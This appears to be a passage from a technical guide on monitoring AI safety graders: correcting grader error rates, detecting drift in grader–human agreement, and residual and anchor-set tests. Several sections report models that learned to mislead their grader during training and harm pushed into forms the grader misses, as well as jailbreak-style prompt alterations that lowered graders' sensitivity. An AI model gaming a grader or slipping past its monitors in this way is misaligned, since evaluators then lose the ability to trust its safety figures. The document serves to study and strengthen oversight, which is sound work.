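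Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. They measured risk as the share of wrong answers, not as harm. Each step had one question with a known answer and 15 whose answers a second model supplied. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The true running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the known answers raised it at about step 530.

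The second model thus shortened a delay of 250 steps by about 30. Better models helped more. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The weight also mattered. With a fixed weight of 1, the alarm with Qwen2.5-VL-3B came at step 528, hardly earlier than with no second model. By default, these experiments allowed false alarms in up to 25% of runs, so an evaluator who allows only 5% should expect longer delays.

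The size of a step also matters, because the method's margin allows for each step's estimate falling anywhere in its possible range, however many ratings went into it. With a 5% error allowance for the running rate, the margin after t steps is at least 3/t. If a step is a week, the margin after a full year is still at least 5.8 percentage points, which is too wide to monitor a harm rate of 5%. Making each human rating its own step, together with a share of the unrated responses, works better. With 200 ratings and 20,000 graded responses a week, each step would have one rating and 100 unrated responses.

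Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay. Suppose the limit is 7% and the harm rate has been 10% since monitoring began. With 5% allowed for error and the best tuning, an alarm in the running example would take about 730 ratings (roughly three and a half weeks) without the grader and about 580 (roughly three weeks) with it. The grader halves the variance but saves only a fifth of the ratings, because subtracting its verdicts also widens the range of values a single step can take.

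### A jump after a long good spell

Because the method tracks the average since monitoring began, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose the harm rate is 5% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 10%, with a tolerance of 2 points. After k bad weeks, the running harm rate is

(40 × 5% + k × 10%) / (40 + k).

This first exceeds 7% when k is 27. Even with perfect weekly measurements of the harm rate, an evaluator would wait more than six months for an alarm, while the system gave twice as many harmful responses as before. After two good years, the wait would be 70 weeks.

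Zhang and colleagues chose the running average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, and they point to other methods, mostly based on betting, that test the current rate instead. Those methods also need care, because the stake can become very small while the harm rate is low. In the betting game above, a harm rate of 5% and 200 ratings a week would typically divide the stake by about 28 every week. After a few good months, the stake would take a long time to recover, even if harm rose sharply.

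Restarting helps in both cases. If the evaluator began a new running average every 13 weeks, a jump from 5% to 10% would push the average above the tolerance within six weeks, again assuming perfect measurement. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year at 5%, each of the four periods could be allowed a 1.25% chance of a false alarm. In 2022, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo proposed e-detectors, which go further by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the stakes. An e-detector limits how often false alarms occur on average, rather than the chance that one ever occurs. That guarantee is usually more useful for a monitor meant to run for years, since the evaluator can plan for one unnecessary investigation every year or two.

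## What changes the link between grader and human ratings

Link drift is a change in the link between grader and human ratings, either over time or between systems. It can make a correction based on old human ratings wrong. The table shows how different changes would affect the running example. The sizes of the changes are assumptions. The last column applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates.

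| What changed | Harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 80% | 96% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts provoke more harm of the same kinds | 8% | 80% | 96% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| System writes harmful responses in a style the grader misreads | 5% | 56% | 96% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| System discusses the topic more when it refuses | 5% | 80% | 94.5% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
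| Grader becomes stricter | 5% | 90% | 92% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Rubric counts more responses as harmful | 8% | 52% | 96% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Developer trains the system on the grader's score | 3.2% | 12.5% | 96% | 4.3% | 0.4% |

Apart from the row where nothing changes, the correction is right only when the prompts change the harm rate but not the grader's error rates. When the link between grader and human ratings changes, the flag rates on a dashboard could rise, fall or stay the same.

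### The style of the responses

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of a response affects safety classifiers when its content stays the same. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human raters, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story without changing its meaning. People rated the new versions without seeing the old labels and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety classifiers labelled the same responses, and the story style had the largest effect on their labels.

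| Grader | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False flags, original | False flags, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase in missed harm comes from 12 of 50 harmful responses, so its 95% interval extends at least 12 points either way. For three of the graders, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as would happen with a higher threshold, and both changes lower the flag rate. At a harm rate of 5%, the HarmBench classifier would flag 25% of responses in the original style and 17% in the story style, so a dashboard would show an improvement of about a third even though human ratings had not changed.

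Other styles raised miss rates less. Bullet lists changed each grader's miss rate by at most two points, and the news style raised the miss rate by more than two points only for the HarmBench classifier. Llama Guard 3's miss rate was no higher in any new style than in the original. Responses deliberately crafted to mislead a grader can defeat it completely, but a new model version can change response style without anyone intending to affect the grader.

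### Languages and prompts

How often graders disagree with people often depends on the language. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated graders differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. UK AISI describes a joint test of AI agents in which graders and people disagreed on about 23% of the safety ratings for one model and 28% for another. The graders were more lenient than people in most languages, which suggests lower sensitivity. If a system's traffic shifted towards those languages, its flag rate could fall while its harm rate stayed the same.

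Some graders have agreed closely with human ratings in new languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa between grader and human labels of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The raters used the same safety policy and scoring guidelines as the grader, which probably helped. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three graders agreed with people on about 94% of responses, averaged over languages, in samples that were half harmful. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a lower kappa of 0.63 for GPT-4o across South Asian languages, using four labels that included "ambiguous". These results show that graders can agree well with people outside English, but an average can hide a language where agreement is poor.

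New prompts usually change the harm rate, and they may change the grader's errors too. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 538 direct prompts in Chinese and 8,877 altered versions designed to get around their safety training. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of the direct prompts and 12% to 30% of the altered ones led to unsafe responses. Two of the 21 kinds of alteration also lowered the sensitivity of all seven graders, so correcting the harm rate with the old error rates could understate the harm on those prompts. The reference labels came mostly from several models, with experts checking samples, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings of every response.

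A grader can also become less accurate as new slang and events appear after its training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the end of the graders' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, by an average of 0.06 across 13 graders. These graders were classifying users' requests, but new slang in a response would pose the same difficulty.

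Tuning a grader on a narrow set of examples makes it more likely to disagree with human ratings on other examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a grader prompt reached 80% agreement with human labels on 15 directories of software, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. This was not a safety test, and some of the drop probably came from fitting the prompt too closely to the small sample.

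### When attacks, models and topics all change

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests graders under three kinds of shift at once. Attack shift means adversarial prompts distort the responses. Model shift means the responses come from a model the grader was not validated on. Data shift means some topics are harder to judge than others. The study used 100 HarmBench requests, five attack methods and four open-weight models, and collected human ratings for 6,642 responses.

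For its main comparison, the study selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack. A grader that gives every response the same label would therefore be right half the time. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right for 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another grader, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack. Where the AUC is near 0.5, the grader does no better than chance, and changing its threshold wouldn't help.

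AUC doesn't depend on how common harm is, so balancing the sample doesn't explain these poor AUCs. Balancing does lower accuracy compared with ordinary use, where harm is rare and even a grader that never flags anything is usually right.

How the study chose responses for human rating matters more. People rated only responses that another grader, from StrongREJECT, had already flagged, and they judged just 22% of these harmful. The sample was therefore mostly missing ordinary refusals, which graders usually handle well. For example, if StrongREJECT's grader wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses, and a second grader flagged half of those and 1% of the rest, the second grader's specificity would be 50% in the study but 97% in ordinary use. A grader that gave exactly the same yes-or-no verdicts as StrongREJECT's would flag every response in this sample, so its AUC would be 0.5.

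The study therefore gives little indication of how accurate these graders are on ordinary traffic. It gives much better evidence that one grader can't reliably identify another's false flags when people are attacking the system. A majority vote would not fix this, because the four graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a type of request and were still wrong. Some of the disagreement between graders and raters may also come from the rubric. Raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, while a grader might require usable help.

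### The grader's version, prompt and threshold

Lowering a grader's threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Switching to a new model version or prompt can raise or lower either one. If the flag rates of several systems jump at once, the grader has probably changed, although the rates won't all move by the same amount.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade the same responses from six models. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from rewording alone, without changing the prompt's structure or the role it assigned to the grader. Switching from one such rewording to another raised DeepSeek's rate by 20 percentage points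 and GPT-4.1's by 2. An evaluator who changed the prompt therefore couldn't convert old figures to new ones by adding a fixed amount.

The effect also depended on the topic. The harm rate for copyright requests varied by up to 39.6 points between prompts, while the rate for harassment was zero with every prompt. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that disagreement between graders depended on the safety criterion. Zhang had no human ratings, so we can't tell which wording was most accurate, or whether the stricter prompts caught more harm or just raised more false alarms.

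### Systems from the grader's own model family

Some studies cited earlier suggest that a grader can favour its own model family. Such a grader may miss more harm from those models or raise fewer false alarms about them. Either would make a system look safer when its developer switched to a model related to the grader. Comparing a grader's scores for its own family with its scores for others is a poor test of this bias because the difference also reflects the quality of the responses, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out.

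*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different graders treated the same family's responses. Graders from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families chose between pairs of responses to 194 prompts. On average, a family's responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own grader than from the other three. A naive comparison that ignored response quality would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen, which had the strongest responses, and about zero for Yi, which had the weakest, but the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both. The overall effect remained when the study allowed for human preferences on some of the pairs.

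Other studies disagree about how general this effect is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral graders did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and found no such preference in any of three families. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models assessed sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The models showed no preference for their own choices when authorship was hidden, but gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own.

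These four studies measured quality, not harm. *SafePro* (2026) tested agents on harmful professional tasks, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as both agents and graders. None of the graders rated its own model as safer than the others. That alone is weak evidence against bias, because a biased grader could still rate its own model as less safe if that model was much worse. But the graders also agreed on how the models compared, which makes a large family bias unlikely in that test. Testing the grader separately on each system, as described earlier, would reveal such a bias.

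### The raters and the rubric

A new rubric can change the link even if the system and the grader stay the same. In the table, another 3% of responses count as harmful under the new rubric. The grader flags about 4% of these, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 52%, but its flag rate stays the same. Changing the raters can have the same effect, as the gap between expert and crowd ratings in the DICES data suggests.

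Updating the safety definition in a grader's prompt may not be enough to make the grader apply it. Alloula and colleagues gave their graders two new definitions. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe, and the other treated even neutral information about sensitive topics as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts, when they should have changed more than 15% under the new definitions. Removing the original definition barely affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had mostly been applying a standard learned in training.

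If the grader in the running example made a third of the required changes, its flag rate would rise by one point while the human-rated harm rate rose by three. As a partial remedy, Alloula and colleagues asked graders for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", with the same definitions, and the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts.

### Selection pressure on the score

Training a system on a grader's score rewards it for avoiding harm that the grader catches, but not harm that the grader misses. In the running example, the grader catches harm in 4% of responses and misses it in another 1%. Suppose training changes nine tenths of the harmful responses that the grader catches. Half of those become harmless, and the rest stay harmful in a form that the grader misses. The harm rate is then

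0.4% + 1.0% + 1.8% = 3.2%,

and the grader catches only 0.4 of those 3.2 points, a sensitivity of 12.5%. The system's harm rate has fallen by about a third, but the old correction shows a fall of more than 90%. If training also removed many of the false flags, the flag rate could drop below 4% and the corrected rate would be negative.

Choosing between finished versions can have a similar effect. Suppose several versions all have a harm rate of 5% and a specificity of 96%, but the grader's sensitivity ranges from 60% to 90%. Their flag rates would range from 6.8% to 8.3%, and a developer who picked the version with the lowest rate would get the one whose harm the grader misses most often.

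Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a treatment by a marker, such as a blood test or heart rhythm, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets discussed several failures of such markers in 1996. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors expected this to prevent deaths. In a randomised trial, patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the marker but harms the patient.

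In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid marker. Among patients with the same marker value, the outcome should not depend on which treatment they received. For a grader, this means that among responses with the same score, people must find the same share harmful before and after training. In the training example above, the share of unflagged responses that are harmful rises from 1.1% to 2.9%, so the condition fails. An imperfect grader will usually fail this condition whenever the harm rate changes, even if its error rates stay the same.

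The flag rate moves in the wrong direction only if the grader's errors change enough to outweigh the change in the harm rate. For example, if the harm rate rose from 5% to 6% while the grader's sensitivity fell from 80% to 50%, the flag rate would fall from 7.8% to 6.8%.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to imitate the quality scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small graders' scores. When the small graders scored without reasoning first, the trained models eventually got close to the maximum score from those graders, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger graders delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

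Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which graders would fail. Two four-billion-parameter reasoning graders agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well (alphas of 0.85 and 0.86). Training with the first grader lowered the scores gpt-oss-120b gave, while training with the second raised them.

Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from one of the models whose scores had risen and found that it had learned to write text that misled gpt-oss-120b instead of answering the user. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. A second grader from outside the training process may therefore share the weakness that training exploited. In this case, people found the weakness only by reading the outputs.

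Models can exploit a grader without producing unusual text. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on school maths problems using graders' verdicts, and the exploits it observed were ordinary wrong solutions that the graders accepted. This is closer to the worked example, in which training favours harm that the grader already misses.

Whether a model learns to exploit a weakness in the grader also depends on how often it produces responses that trigger that weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a maths grader designed to accept any answer in a particular format. In one run, the model began exploiting the grader after about 300 accepted examples. In another, it produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the grader. The study counted only the rise in wrongly accepted answers since the start of training, which excludes errors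 the grader was already making.

Keeping only the response a grader scores as most harmful can also exaggerate harm. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this after trying many variations of a request. If each harmless response had an independent 4% chance of being falsely flagged, 100 attempts would produce at least one false flag 98% of the time, even against a system that never gave a harmful response. In the study's example with the smallest Gemma model, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the study multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed.

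The training experiments measured maths and general quality, so they don't show how quickly safety training would reduce a grader's sensitivity to harm. But the mechanism requires only that the grader makes mistakes and that someone uses its scores to train or choose the system. An evaluator should ask whether the developer did this with the same grader or a closely related one. If so, error rates measured on an earlier version are unsafe to reuse, and the new human-rated sample needs plenty of unflagged responses, because the harm that gets through selection will be among them.

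## Detecting a changed link and finding its cause

In the earlier table, the broader rubric raised the human-rated harm rate from 5% to 8%, but the flag rate stayed at 7.8%. An evaluator watching only the grader's output would have noticed nothing unusual. Detecting a changed link requires human ratings, either new ratings of fresh responses or existing ratings of responses that the grader scores again.

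### Why the scores can't reveal link drift

Suppose X is everything the evaluator has without new human ratings, such as prompts, responses and grader scores, and Y is the rating a person would give. Any statistic calculated from X alone behaves the same way as long as the distribution of X stays the same, even if people would now rate the same responses differently. So neither the flag rate nor a histogram of scores would reveal such a change in ratings.

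*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a mathematical limit of monitoring without labels, which is that it cannot detect a change in only the relation between inputs and outcomes. When the paper tested such a change, none of its unlabelled measures changed. The argument already implies this result, so the test is more a check that the software works than a confirmation of the theory.

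*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes virtual drift, where only X changes, from real drift, where only the relation between X and Y changes, and mixture drift, where both change. An evaluator without labels can detect only virtual and mixture drift and can't tell them apart, as in the earlier example of a flag rate that fell to 6.8%.

*Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that detectors that work without labels rely on the assumption that the inputs and the relation often change together. This is fair for a new model version, which may change both the style of the responses and the grader's errors. A sudden shift in the scores is therefore a good reason to collect human ratings early, though a steady distribution doesn't justify skipping them.

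### Is the mean residual zero?

The residual test checks directly whether an old correction still works. The evaluator uses the mapping from scores to expected human ratings fitted on the old sample, which in the running example predicts 0.513 for a flagged response and 0.011 for an unflagged one. People then rate a random sample of new responses. The evaluator subtracts the prediction from each rating and tests whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

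The average residual is the human-rated harm rate minus the mapped rate, so apart from sampling error it equals the error in the corrected rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) runs this test separately for each system and advises against publishing a system's absolute score if the system fails.

Landesberg and Narayan tried it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every prompt. GPT-4.1-nano graded the answers for quality, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores. They fitted the mapping on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it on answers from the other four systems: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers.

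The mapping passed for the first three systems. For the deliberately unhelpful system, the mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001), so the mapped scores were far too high. All five systems received the same prompts, so monitoring the prompts would not have revealed the problem.

This error was easy to detect because it was nearly a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. In the running example, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.17, so 200 random ratings give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. A test at the 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 3.4 points, which is two thirds of the harm rate. With 50 ratings, the error would have to be nearly 7 points for the same chance of detection.

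A passed test doesn't show that the correction holds. Even if the mean residual from 200 ratings were exactly zero, its 95% interval would extend 2.4 points either way. Publishing that interval is more informative than publishing "passed". Narrowing it to one point either way takes about 1,100 ratings.

The main experiment also used another model as the reference instead of people, so the test can't detect mistakes that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano share. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using unit tests as the reference for short programs. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), which is consistent with the concern that graders may favour models from their own family.

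#### Errors that cancel

A mean residual of zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 61% while its specificity falls from 96% to 95%. As a share of all responses, correct flags fall by 0.95 percentage points and false flags rise by the same amount. The flag rate therefore stays at 7.8% and the mean residual is zero, although the grader now misses 39% of harmful responses.

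The corrected total for that round would still be right, which may be enough for a single published figure. But the two errors may not balance if the evaluator reuses the mapping for one language or policy area. Landesberg and Narayan suggest splitting the responses into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. A yes-or-no grader gives only two groups. In this example, people would find harm in 39% of flagged responses instead of 51%, and in 2.1% of unflagged ones instead of 1.1%.

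#### An alarm without a worse grader

The residual test can also fail when the grader's error rates haven't changed. If the harm rate rises to 8%, the regression mapping gives 6.1%, as shown earlier, so the mean residual is 1.9 points. Landesberg and Narayan saw the same weakness in their own method. In an experiment on preferences between two answers, about 51% of the test items had the label "A wins". When only 30% of the labelled items had that label, the mapped estimate was 14 points too low, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than one point.

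An evaluator who uses Rogan-Gladen should therefore test its residuals. The predicted value for each response is (verdict − 0.04) / 0.76, which is 1.26 if the response is flagged and −0.05 if it is not. These values fall outside the range of a probability, but their average is the corrected harm rate, and the mean residual stays at zero when only the harm rate changes.

### Comparing the grader with individual raters

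Some organisations compare the grader's judgements with people's on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix did this during trials of short texts that tell viewers why it recommends a title. A grader checked hundreds of thousands of these texts a week and blocked the ones that failed.

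Each week people rated about 300 of them. The sample covered texts that had passed at once, texts that had passed after revision and texts that the system had dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rated each text, and their majority vote served as the reference. Kong and colleagues then scored the grader and every individual rater against that vote, and raised an alert if

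grader's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

They applied the rule to the share of bad texts the grader caught, the share of good texts it passed, and how often it rejected a bad text for the same reason as the raters. They also applied it separately to new titles, where they expected problems to appear first. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent of a new title would be a new language, policy area or model version.

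The threshold falls when the sample is harder, because raters disagree more. This avoids penalizing the grader for a hard sample, but it can hide a change in the link. If three raters caught 95%, 85% and 75% of the harmful responses, the average would be 85%, the standard deviation 10 points and the threshold 65%. A grader that dropped from 85% to 66% would not trigger an alert. The rule checks only whether the grader is still acceptable compared with human raters, so the evaluator should also plot the grader's own results from week to week.

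The majority vote includes each rater's own rating, which works in the other direction by raising the raters' agreement with the majority relative to the grader's. If each of three raters independently recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, each will agree with the majority on 91% of harmful responses. A fourth person who is just as good but, like the grader, has no vote would agree on only 88%.

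In five weeks of testing, the grader never fell below the threshold, even on new titles, so the alert was never triggered and we can't tell how well it works. Safety evaluators would also have fewer failures to work with. At a harm rate of 5%, a random sample of 300 responses contains only about 15 harmful ones, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on 15 responses has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Rating each of the 300 responses three times, at two minutes per rating, takes 30 hours a week.

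The weekly reading turned up problems that the scores didn't show. Some texts passed or failed depending on how confidently they were phrased. Some comparisons matched stand-up specials that shared the right tags but left out large cultural differences between them. Other texts met every criterion but read oddly. Kong and colleagues changed the rating guidelines to deal with recurring patterns. So someone should read the responses behind the weekly figures, including those on which the grader and the raters agree.

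### Re-scoring an anchor set

Fresh ratings can show that the link has changed without showing why. An anchor set tests for one cause, a change in the grader. It is a fixed set of responses with fixed human ratings, and the current grader rescores the responses at regular intervals. If the verdicts change by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader has changed.

Such changes are common. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 graders of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. Between consecutive models, the only reliable improvement was from the smallest Qwen3 grader to the next size up. A new release may shift scores without making them more accurate.

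*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the shifts on 977 Portuguese school essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes moved the average mark, by between 19 and 133 points, and three made the grader stricter. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also tried monitoring agreement with the human marks instead of the average mark. With this method, 20 essays gave a 77% chance of detecting the largest change. Correlation would have been a particularly poor measure to monitor, because all 12 graders' marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, while their average marks differed by up to 219 points.

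Anchors can also misrepresent how much the grader has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors, half of which had been picked as clearly sound or clearly flawed. On 220 other proposals, the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The evaluator should use anchors to check whether the grader has changed, and ordinary responses to estimate how much the change matters.

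An average can miss the most serious kind of change, in which the grader gives nearly every item the same score. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so reading the justifications would not have exposed the fault. In a separate test, the model could still tell good code from bad, which is a reason to take anchors from the evaluation's own domain.

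Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 anchor scores for three faults in order: scores that have bunched together, a ranking that has changed more than it does when the same version scores everything twice, and scores that have simply moved up or down. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data. The rule then gave plausible diagnoses for two later model changes, and they confirmed one of these diagnoses on a larger set of proposals.

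In the running example, the 1,000 human-rated responses can double as the anchor set. At the price RAND paid for GPT-4.1, scoring them again costs about $4. The evaluator should score them twice before monitoring starts to learn how many verdicts change by chance, and then count changes separately for harmful and harmless anchors. The grader's developer shouldn't get the set, because a grader trained on those responses could score them correctly even if its verdicts on other responses had changed.

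### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

In *Who Drifted*, Li combines anchors with ordinary monitoring to decide whether the system or the grader has changed. The method tracks two e-processes, the running stakes described earlier, and compares when each raises an alarm.

1. Before monitoring starts, the grader scores every anchor. For each one the evaluator calculates a gap, (grader's score − human rating + 1) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the two agree. The average over all anchors is the baseline.
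2. During monitoring, the current grader re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new responses.
3. The anchor process bets that the average gap has moved from the baseline, with separate stakes for a rise and a fall. Each re-scoring multiplies a stake by 1 + λ × (baseline − gap), or by the same expression with the sign reversed, where λ is the size of the bet.
4. The main process bets that the system's quality has fallen. A cheap grader scores every new response, and the expensive grader under suspicion scores a sample of them.
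5. If only the main process raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchor process raises one first, or within a set number of responses after the main process, the verdict is "judge", meaning that the grader has changed.

The waiting period in the last step is called the guard window. A stricter grader lowers the scores of new responses too, so the main process may raise its alarm before the anchors do. Without the guard window, the evaluator would then blame the system for a change in the grader.

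Li tested the method on ratings of assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and on summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each test used 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and allowed each process a 10% chance of a false alarm. The main setup had 200 anchors and re-scored one for every five items.

| Change to the grader | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version (Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash), detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
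| Stricter prompt, blamed on the grader, window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, blamed on the grader, window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The method never attributed the effects of the grader's version change to the system, partly because the new version was more lenient and the main process tests only for falling scores. Detection was also slow, taking about 500 items on the assistant responses, or 100 anchor re-scorings, because the average scores had moved by no more than 0.07. Individual scores changed much more often than this small shift suggests. The two versions gave the same score to 63% to 83% of the responses, depending on the rubric.

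The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowers scores and can set off the main process. Half of the 120 streams also contained a real fall in the system's quality. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those streams, reasoning that nobody should trust the main alarm while the grader is in doubt. That is reasonable, but the real fall goes unreported until the evaluator has dealt with the grader.

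Other detectors did worse on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of assistant responses and 67% of unchanged summary streams. The Page-Hinkley test, a classical method that accumulates small deviations, had false alarm rates of 8% and 3% on assistant responses and summaries, respectively, after Li calibrated it on unchanged streams, but it detected the version change in only 8% of the streams of assistant responses and 40% of the summary streams.

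Having too few anchors can lead the method to identify the wrong cause, which is worse than a slow alarm. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the main process detected changes faster than the anchors did. When the grader underwent a large artificial change, the method wrongly attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 cases on the assistant responses and 58 of 60 on the summaries. The same anchor set detected the real version change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. An evaluator who monitors the system more often therefore has to re-score more anchors too.

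#### What the method assumes

This method requires the human ratings on the anchors to stay valid. If the evaluator changes the rubric and updates the grader to match, the method will flag a grader that is working correctly. It also pools all topics, so it could miss a change that affects only one of them, such as questions about medicines.

The gap needs adjusting when harm is rare, because a fall in sensitivity then barely changes the average. In the running example's 1,000 anchors, 10 misses and 38 false flags give an average gap of 0.514. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the number of misses would double, but the average would fall only to 0.509. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless anchors, the same fall in sensitivity would lower the average from 0.46 to 0.41. Separate processes for harmful and harmless anchors are better still, because then a loss of sensitivity can't cancel a loss of specificity.

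A more basic limit is that anchors reveal only changes in the grader. Suppose a new version of the system writes its harmful responses in a style that the grader misses. The old anchors don't contain that style, so their scores don't change. If the system's scores fall, the only verdict Li's method can give is "system", and if they rise, it can't give one. It can't distinguish a system that has become worse from one whose responses the grader now misjudges. An evaluator who suspects a particular style could rewrite harmful anchors in it, as Eiras and colleagues did, and have people confirm that the ratings still hold.

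Li's single-author preprint covers helpfulness and summary quality, where every response has a graded score. Nobody has shown that its method works as well on rare harmful responses. The proven limit on false alarms should carry over to safety ratings, but the detection rates may not.

### What it costs to detect a fall in sensitivity

Suppose that the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% while the harm rate stays at 5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the evaluator needs about

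n = [ (1.96 × s₀ + 0.84 × s₁) / shift ]²

observations. The shift is the change to be detected, s₁ is the standard deviation of one observation after the change, and s₀ is the one used to set the alarm threshold. For harmful anchors, s₀ is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40, s₁ is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 and the shift is 0.20, which gives 36. For the mean residual, the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from the new ratings, so s₀ and s₁ are equal.

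| Check | Before | After | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean residual on random responses | 0 | 0.5 points | about 11,400 new ratings |
| Share of unflagged responses that people rate harmful | 1.1% | 2.1% | about 940 new ratings |
| Share of harmful anchors that the grader flags | 80% | 60% | 36 re-scorings, no new ratings |

The mean residual does so badly because the change has opposite effects in the two groups, which partly cancel. People find more harm than the mapping predicts in unflagged responses, which adds 1.0 point to the average, and less in flagged responses, which subtracts 0.5 points.

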